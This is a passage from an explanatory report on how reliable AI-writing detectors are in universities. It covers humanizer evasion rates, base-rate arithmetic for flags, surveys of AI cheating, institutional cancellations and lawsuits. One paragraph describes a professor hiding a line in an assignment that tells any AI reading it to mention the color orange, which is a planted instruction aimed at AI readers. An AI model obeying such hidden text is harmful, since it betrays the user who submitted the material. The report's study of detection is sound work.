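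The company's result is very hard to reconcile with the 4% that Karr and colleagues measured for GPTZero. The company chose the benchmark, which averages over many tools, some probably much easier to detect than others. The two tests may also have used different releases of the detector and the humanizer. For text from a current humanizer, Karr and colleagues' independent result deserves more weight, although a different humanizer could have given a different rate.

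A detector can catch more reworded text if it also flags more human writing. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, asked a general-purpose AI model called Jev who had produced each of a set of texts based on US government prose. Jev identified 80% of the humanized texts as AI, but also 24% of the human originals. When 2026 AI models rewrote 38 of the passages in a stiff, polished style, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT scored a rewrite as more machine-like than a human original less than 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The sample is small and the style was deliberately exaggerated, but low perplexity may no longer be a dependable sign of AI writing.

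### Whether the facts survive rewording

Rewording an answer to escape detection is of limited use to a student if it makes the answer wrong. Wang and colleagues checked this for 11 commercial humanizers by comparing the numbers, names and quoted phrases in AI-written texts before and after humanizing. Depending on the humanizer, 35–65% of the texts that contained such details had at least one changed or dropped. Many of the altered quotations were only sample phrases or terms, which can be reworded without necessarily introducing an error. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11–58%.

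Each humanizer had only 20 eligible texts, and the automatic checker used for the comparisons made some mistakes. Most facts survived, and even the humanizer that altered the most numbers changed or lost only 13 of 56. But the answer to a quantitative question can be a single number, so some of the Abu Dhabi answers that escaped detection may have lost marks because a number was wrong.

Wang and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how well a humanizer evaded detection and how many details it preserved. The two humanizers that were worst at evading detectors still altered details in about half of the texts.

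## Deciding what a detector's verdict proves about a student

In late January and early February 2023, Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 151 students and 60 professors at NYU Abu Dhabi. They found that 57% of the students planned to use ChatGPT to help with assignments and 69% of the professors planned to treat its use as plagiarism. Most students expected their peers to use it, and most professors expected their colleagues to call that plagiarism. The researchers thought both attitudes were likely to become norms, which would give students a reason to hide their use of ChatGPT and professors a reason to look for it.

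The survey reached only 7% of the university's students and 15% of its professors, so the percentages are rough. The conflict may also be milder than it appears. A student who planned to use ChatGPT to "assist" with an assignment may only have wanted it to explain a concept, and both groups tended to agree that students should acknowledge using it.

Fear of getting caught does not seem to have deterred many students. In a survey of 1,601 students and educators in five countries, 74% of the students said they would use ChatGPT in their next term. Most of the rest said they did not need it or did not know how to use it, and few gave fear of a penalty as their main reason.

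### What the researchers concluded

Ibrahim and colleagues called current measures for detecting ChatGPT "futile". In NYU Abu Dhabi's announcement, Zaki similarly suggested that there was no way to identify students who cheat with ChatGPT.

"Futile" fairly describes the detectors' performance on paraphrased answers, of which they caught at most 5%. The word is too strong for unedited answers, since GPTZero caught 68% of those and OpenAI's classifier caught 51%. Zaki's point about identifying students is more convincing. If a detector flags many honest students as well as AI-written answers, a lecturer cannot tell from a flag whether a student cheated.

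Rahwan told Nature Middle East that teachers must be sure that the student who receives a grade did the work, because grades affect scholarships, jobs and sometimes salaries (Mansour, *Reading between the ChatGPT battle lines of students and educators*, 2023). He also worried that students who depended on ChatGPT completely would lose the ability to express ideas in their own words, though he thought it could help some students write better.

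The researchers did not recommend a policy, but they feared that the return to handwritten and oral exams at some universities could undo decades of work on alternatives to high-stakes exams, which put some groups of students at a disadvantage. Igor Chirikov, who studies higher education at UC Berkeley, also objected to supervised exams. He told Kapoor that they test only the skills students can show in a short time, while universities also teach skills that require working on a problem for longer. If universities keep coursework for these reasons, they need to know how far they can trust a detector's flag.

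### The chance that a flagged answer is AI-written

A 5% false-positive rate does not mean that 95% of flags are correct. The rate is a share of human-written answers, whereas a lecturer looking at a flagged answer needs to know what share of flagged answers are AI-written. That depends on the base rate, the share of all submitted answers that are AI-written. If b is the base rate, m the false-negative rate and f the false-positive rate, then

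share of flags that are correct = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The numerator is the share of all answers that are AI-written and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all answers that are human-written but flagged by mistake.

Suppose students submit 1,000 answers and ChatGPT wrote 200 of them. At its 2023 error rates, GPTZero would flag 136 AI-written answers and 144 of the 800 human-written ones. Only 49% of its flags would be correct, so a flagged student would be about as likely to be honest as not. OpenAI's classifier would flag 102 AI-written answers and 40 human-written ones, making 72% of its flags correct. The two tools had almost the same overall accuracy in the Abu Dhabi test, where half the answers were AI-written. In this example, human-written answers outnumber AI-written ones by four to one, so GPTZero's higher false-positive rate matters much more.

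If students paraphrased all 200 AI-written answers, GPTZero would catch 10 of them and wrongly flag 144 others. OpenAI's classifier would catch 4 and wrongly flag 40. Only about 6% of GPTZero's flags and 9% of the classifier's would be correct, compared with 20% if a lecturer picked answers at random. This case is extreme because it assumes that every cheating student uses a paraphrasing tool and finds a version that escapes detection.

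Jabarian and Imas measured a false-positive rate of 0.7% and a miss rate of at most 3% for a newer version of GPTZero. At those rates, it would make 194 correct flags and about 6 wrong ones, so 97% of its flags would be correct. Nearly all of the improvement over the old version comes from the lower false-positive rate. If the newer version still missed 32% of AI answers, as the old one did, 96% of its flags would be correct.

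The table gives the share of flags that would be correct at three base rates.

| Answers that are AI-written | GPTZero, 2023 | OpenAI's classifier, 2023 | Newer GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 19% | 39% | 90% |
| 20% | 49% | 72% | 97% |
| 50% | 79% | 91% | 99% |

The last column is probably optimistic for coursework. If the false-positive rate for short homework answers were 2.4%, as it was for Amazon reviews in the same test, 91% of flags would be correct at a base rate of 20%, and 72% at a base rate of 6%. The figures also assume unedited AI text. If GPTZero detected 4% of AI text, as the Notre Dame team measured after humanizing, and had a false-positive rate of 0.7%, about 59% of flags would be correct at a base rate of 20%.

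### How much coursework AI really writes

The largest survey of undergraduates' AI use appeared in *Science* in May 2026. Chirikov and colleagues collected answers from more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities. According to Kapoor, about two-thirds used generative AI, and at least 9% of those users, or roughly 6% of all the students, said they had cheated with it. The share who said so was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users.

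These numbers are a poor guide to the base rate in a particular course today. The data are from spring 2024, and Chirikov considers them conservative. The researchers asked about cheating indirectly so that students could answer more honestly, but students still had to recognize that they had broken a rule. Chirikov has since told the Miami Herald that AI use was 80% in unpublished 2026 data, though that survey did not ask about cheating. But the 6% is a share of students, and the share of AI-written answers could be lower because someone who cheated once may have written everything else honestly.

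Rates of AI use can be far higher in individual courses. Timothy Paustian, a biology professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, slipped a line into an assignment that told any AI reading it to mention the color orange. This caught at least 60 of the 350 students, or 17%, according to an Agence France-Presse report in Noovo Info's *Pour ou contre l'IA pour les devoirs?* (2026). Others could have read the answer before submitting it and removed the orange. In IDS News' *Academia is divided about AI*, the philosopher Gary Ebbs recalls suspecting up to half of the students in a class at Indiana University in 2025, but a suspicion is weaker evidence than Paustian's count. A lecturer therefore has to allow for base rates from a few percent to perhaps half, and over that range a flag from a 2023 detector went from usually wrong to usually right.

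Even a correct flag may not show misconduct. Palmer reported in *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?* (2026) that universities have no consensus on what separates acceptable AI help from dishonesty. *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how a detector flagged a mathematics professor's op-ed on falling standards as partly AI-assisted. The professor said that AI had only edited the op-ed. If so, the flag was correct, but a reader who took it to mean that AI had written the argument would have been wrong.

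### Washington State University's cancellation

Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026, though it kept the company's plagiarism checker. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, the vice provost, Davis (2026), told instructors that the university had used Turnitin on 148,547 assessments in fall 2024. Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, the low end of the range Davis attributed to Turnitin, that would mean about 1,485 wrong flags in one term.

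This estimate treats every assessment as human-written. If AI had written a fifth of them, there would still have been about 1,190 wrong flags. Davis also gave no estimate of the correct flags, which is a bigger problem. If Turnitin had caught only half of that AI-written fifth, there would have been about 14,900 correct flags, more than twelve for every wrong one. The 1,485 figure is a strong argument against punishing students on a flag alone, but a weaker one against using flags at all.

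Davis's evidence from misconduct hearings is more telling. Between 2023 and 2025, the hearing board found students "not responsible" in a third of its cases about inappropriate AI use because the accuser had submitted only a detector's result as evidence. Some of those students may have cheated, since the finding means only that there was too little evidence against them. But under the university's own policy, none of them should have had to go through a hearing.

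Some staff objected to the decision in a post to the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*. They had received no warning of the mid-semester change. They also pointed out that the university had justified the change largely by citing a misuse it already prohibited. Other instructors, they said, used a flag only as a reason to look further, for example by comparing an essay with the student's earlier writing. Online and writing-heavy courses could not easily switch to in-person exams. The senate replied that the subscription's renewal date explained the timing, but agreed that staff should have had more notice.

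The objection holds for careful instructors, but the hearing figures suggest that a written rule did not stop others from treating the flag as proof.

### What other universities decided

In South Africa, the universities of Cape Town and Stellenbosch dropped their AI detectors in late 2025, and the University of the Free State stopped using them on 1 July 2026. *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026) reports that North-West University kept its detector. The university put the false-positive rate below 1% and called the tool a useful first indicator that lecturers must check. Washington State made the opposite decision based on nearly the same rate, so the two universities disagree less about the software than about what staff will do with its verdicts.

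In *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026), a Boise State University committee advised against adopting detectors and against any use of their output as evidence of misconduct. Noovo Info reports that a growing number of American universities, including Yale and Cornell, prohibit or discourage detectors because they consider them unreliable.

Some universities are leaving Turnitin for reasons other than accuracy. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that the University of Westminster will stop using Turnitin in July 2027, partly because its AI detector risks false positives. Newcastle and Southampton are also leaving, but they cited the possible use of students' work for AI purposes. Turnitin says it trains a classifier to recognize AI text, not a generative model. University College London is phasing out Turnitin's submission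 and marking tool over similar concerns, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026). Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) attributes the end of its AI detection contract to new terms and legal advice.

Moorhouse and Jia reported in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (2026) that many institutions still treat detector scores as evidence in misconduct cases, and that some have set a score above which a student may face discipline. A fixed threshold is hard to defend because the same detector's flags can be much less reliable in a course where few students cheat than in one where many do.

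Courts have begun to review how universities handle such evidence. The law firm Steptoe describes a case in which Turnitin gave an Adelphi University student's essay an AI score of 100%. The university found the student guilty of a violation and rejected an appeal. In January 2026 a New York court refused to dismiss the student's lawsuit, concluding that Adelphi had failed to consider the student's evidence. The University of Minnesota won a similar case after expelling a doctoral student. The professor there had relied on differences from the student's earlier writing and on ideas that the class had not covered, and the student could present evidence and appeal. Steptoe advises universities to treat a flag as a reason to investigate and to let students challenge the detector's reliability.

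### The case for keeping a detector

In the best recent tests, newer detectors rarely flag human writing and still catch most unedited AI work. If 20% of submissions are AI-written, at least nine in ten flags are correct. That makes a flag an excellent reason to talk to a student, even if it is a bad reason to punish one. Detectors miss students who use humanizers, but they are still useful for catching other students who submit AI work.

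Without a detector, instructors also have to rely on their own suspicions, which may be less accurate. Davis cites research in which even people who use AI regularly and are good at recognizing its prose wrongly identified 4% or more of human texts as AI-written, a higher rate than the one claimed for Turnitin. A university that removes its detector because of false positives may instead get false accusations from instructors, which nobody will count. Honest students also have a stake in detecting AI use. Chirikov told Kapoor that AI use on assignments can inflate the grades of a whole course beyond what the students know.

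In *A brief update*, Mills explains why a writing teacher might keep using detection alongside other methods. Mills tells students in advance to expect a close look at what they have shared about their writing process, and possibly a meeting before they get a grade. Mills also invites them to raise worries about these methods and promises not to treat those worries as a sign of dishonesty. *AI Detection and Accountability*, a chapter in an Idaho teaching guide, similarly accepts detection in courses that already collect evidence of how students work.

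Even this limited use has two serious problems. First, small error rates add up. If the false-flag rate were 0.7% and errors fell at random, a student who submitted 40 pieces of work over a degree would have about a one-in-four chance of at least one false flag. In reality, errors probably fall repeatedly on students with a particular style, and some research suggests that non-native writers are at greater risk. Second, detectors change without their users knowing what changed. Mills saw many more flags in fall 2025 and wondered whether Turnitin had altered its algorithm. An instructor in that position cannot easily tell whether the students or the software have changed.

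On balance, the evidence supports using a good current detector to decide which work deserves a closer look, provided that the university can stop staff from accusing students on the strength of a flag alone, which Washington State apparently could not do.

### Handling a flag

Before contacting the student, a lecturer should check that the text suits the tool. A short answer, computer code or a standard definition gives a detector little evidence, and an error rate measured on essays is a poor guide to its accuracy on any of them. Bowdoin College's *The Case Against AI Detectors* adds that repeated checks of the same text can produce very different scores. The lecturer should also check that the course rules prohibited the suspected AI help, because even a correct flag is irrelevant if they allowed it.

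The next step is to examine drafts, notes and the document's version history. These show how the text was written, which can only be estimated from the wording a detector analyzes. It also matters when the evidence was created. Kumar (2026), in *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It*, describes a student who offered a ChatGPT conversation as proof of having written an essay, but the conversation had begun after the professor confronted the student. Missing drafts prove much less, because an honest student may have written the essay in one sitting or in a program that keeps no history.

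The student should then have a chance to explain the work in a meeting, such as why they structured the argument as they did, what a term means, or how they did a calculation. A good explanation is evidence that the student understands the material, which is what the grade is supposed to certify. The meeting also lets the student respond to the suspicion before being charged. It is an imperfect test, because nerves or speaking a second language can make an honest student sound unsure, and a dishonest student can study an AI-written answer beforehand.

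A detector's score should never be the only evidence. A plagiarism checker can point to the source a student copied, so anyone can compare the two texts, but an AI detector has no source to show, and the student can't check its verdict. A second detector adds less evidence than it seems to, because detectors can share the same weaknesses, as they did in the 2023 test on English-proficiency essays.
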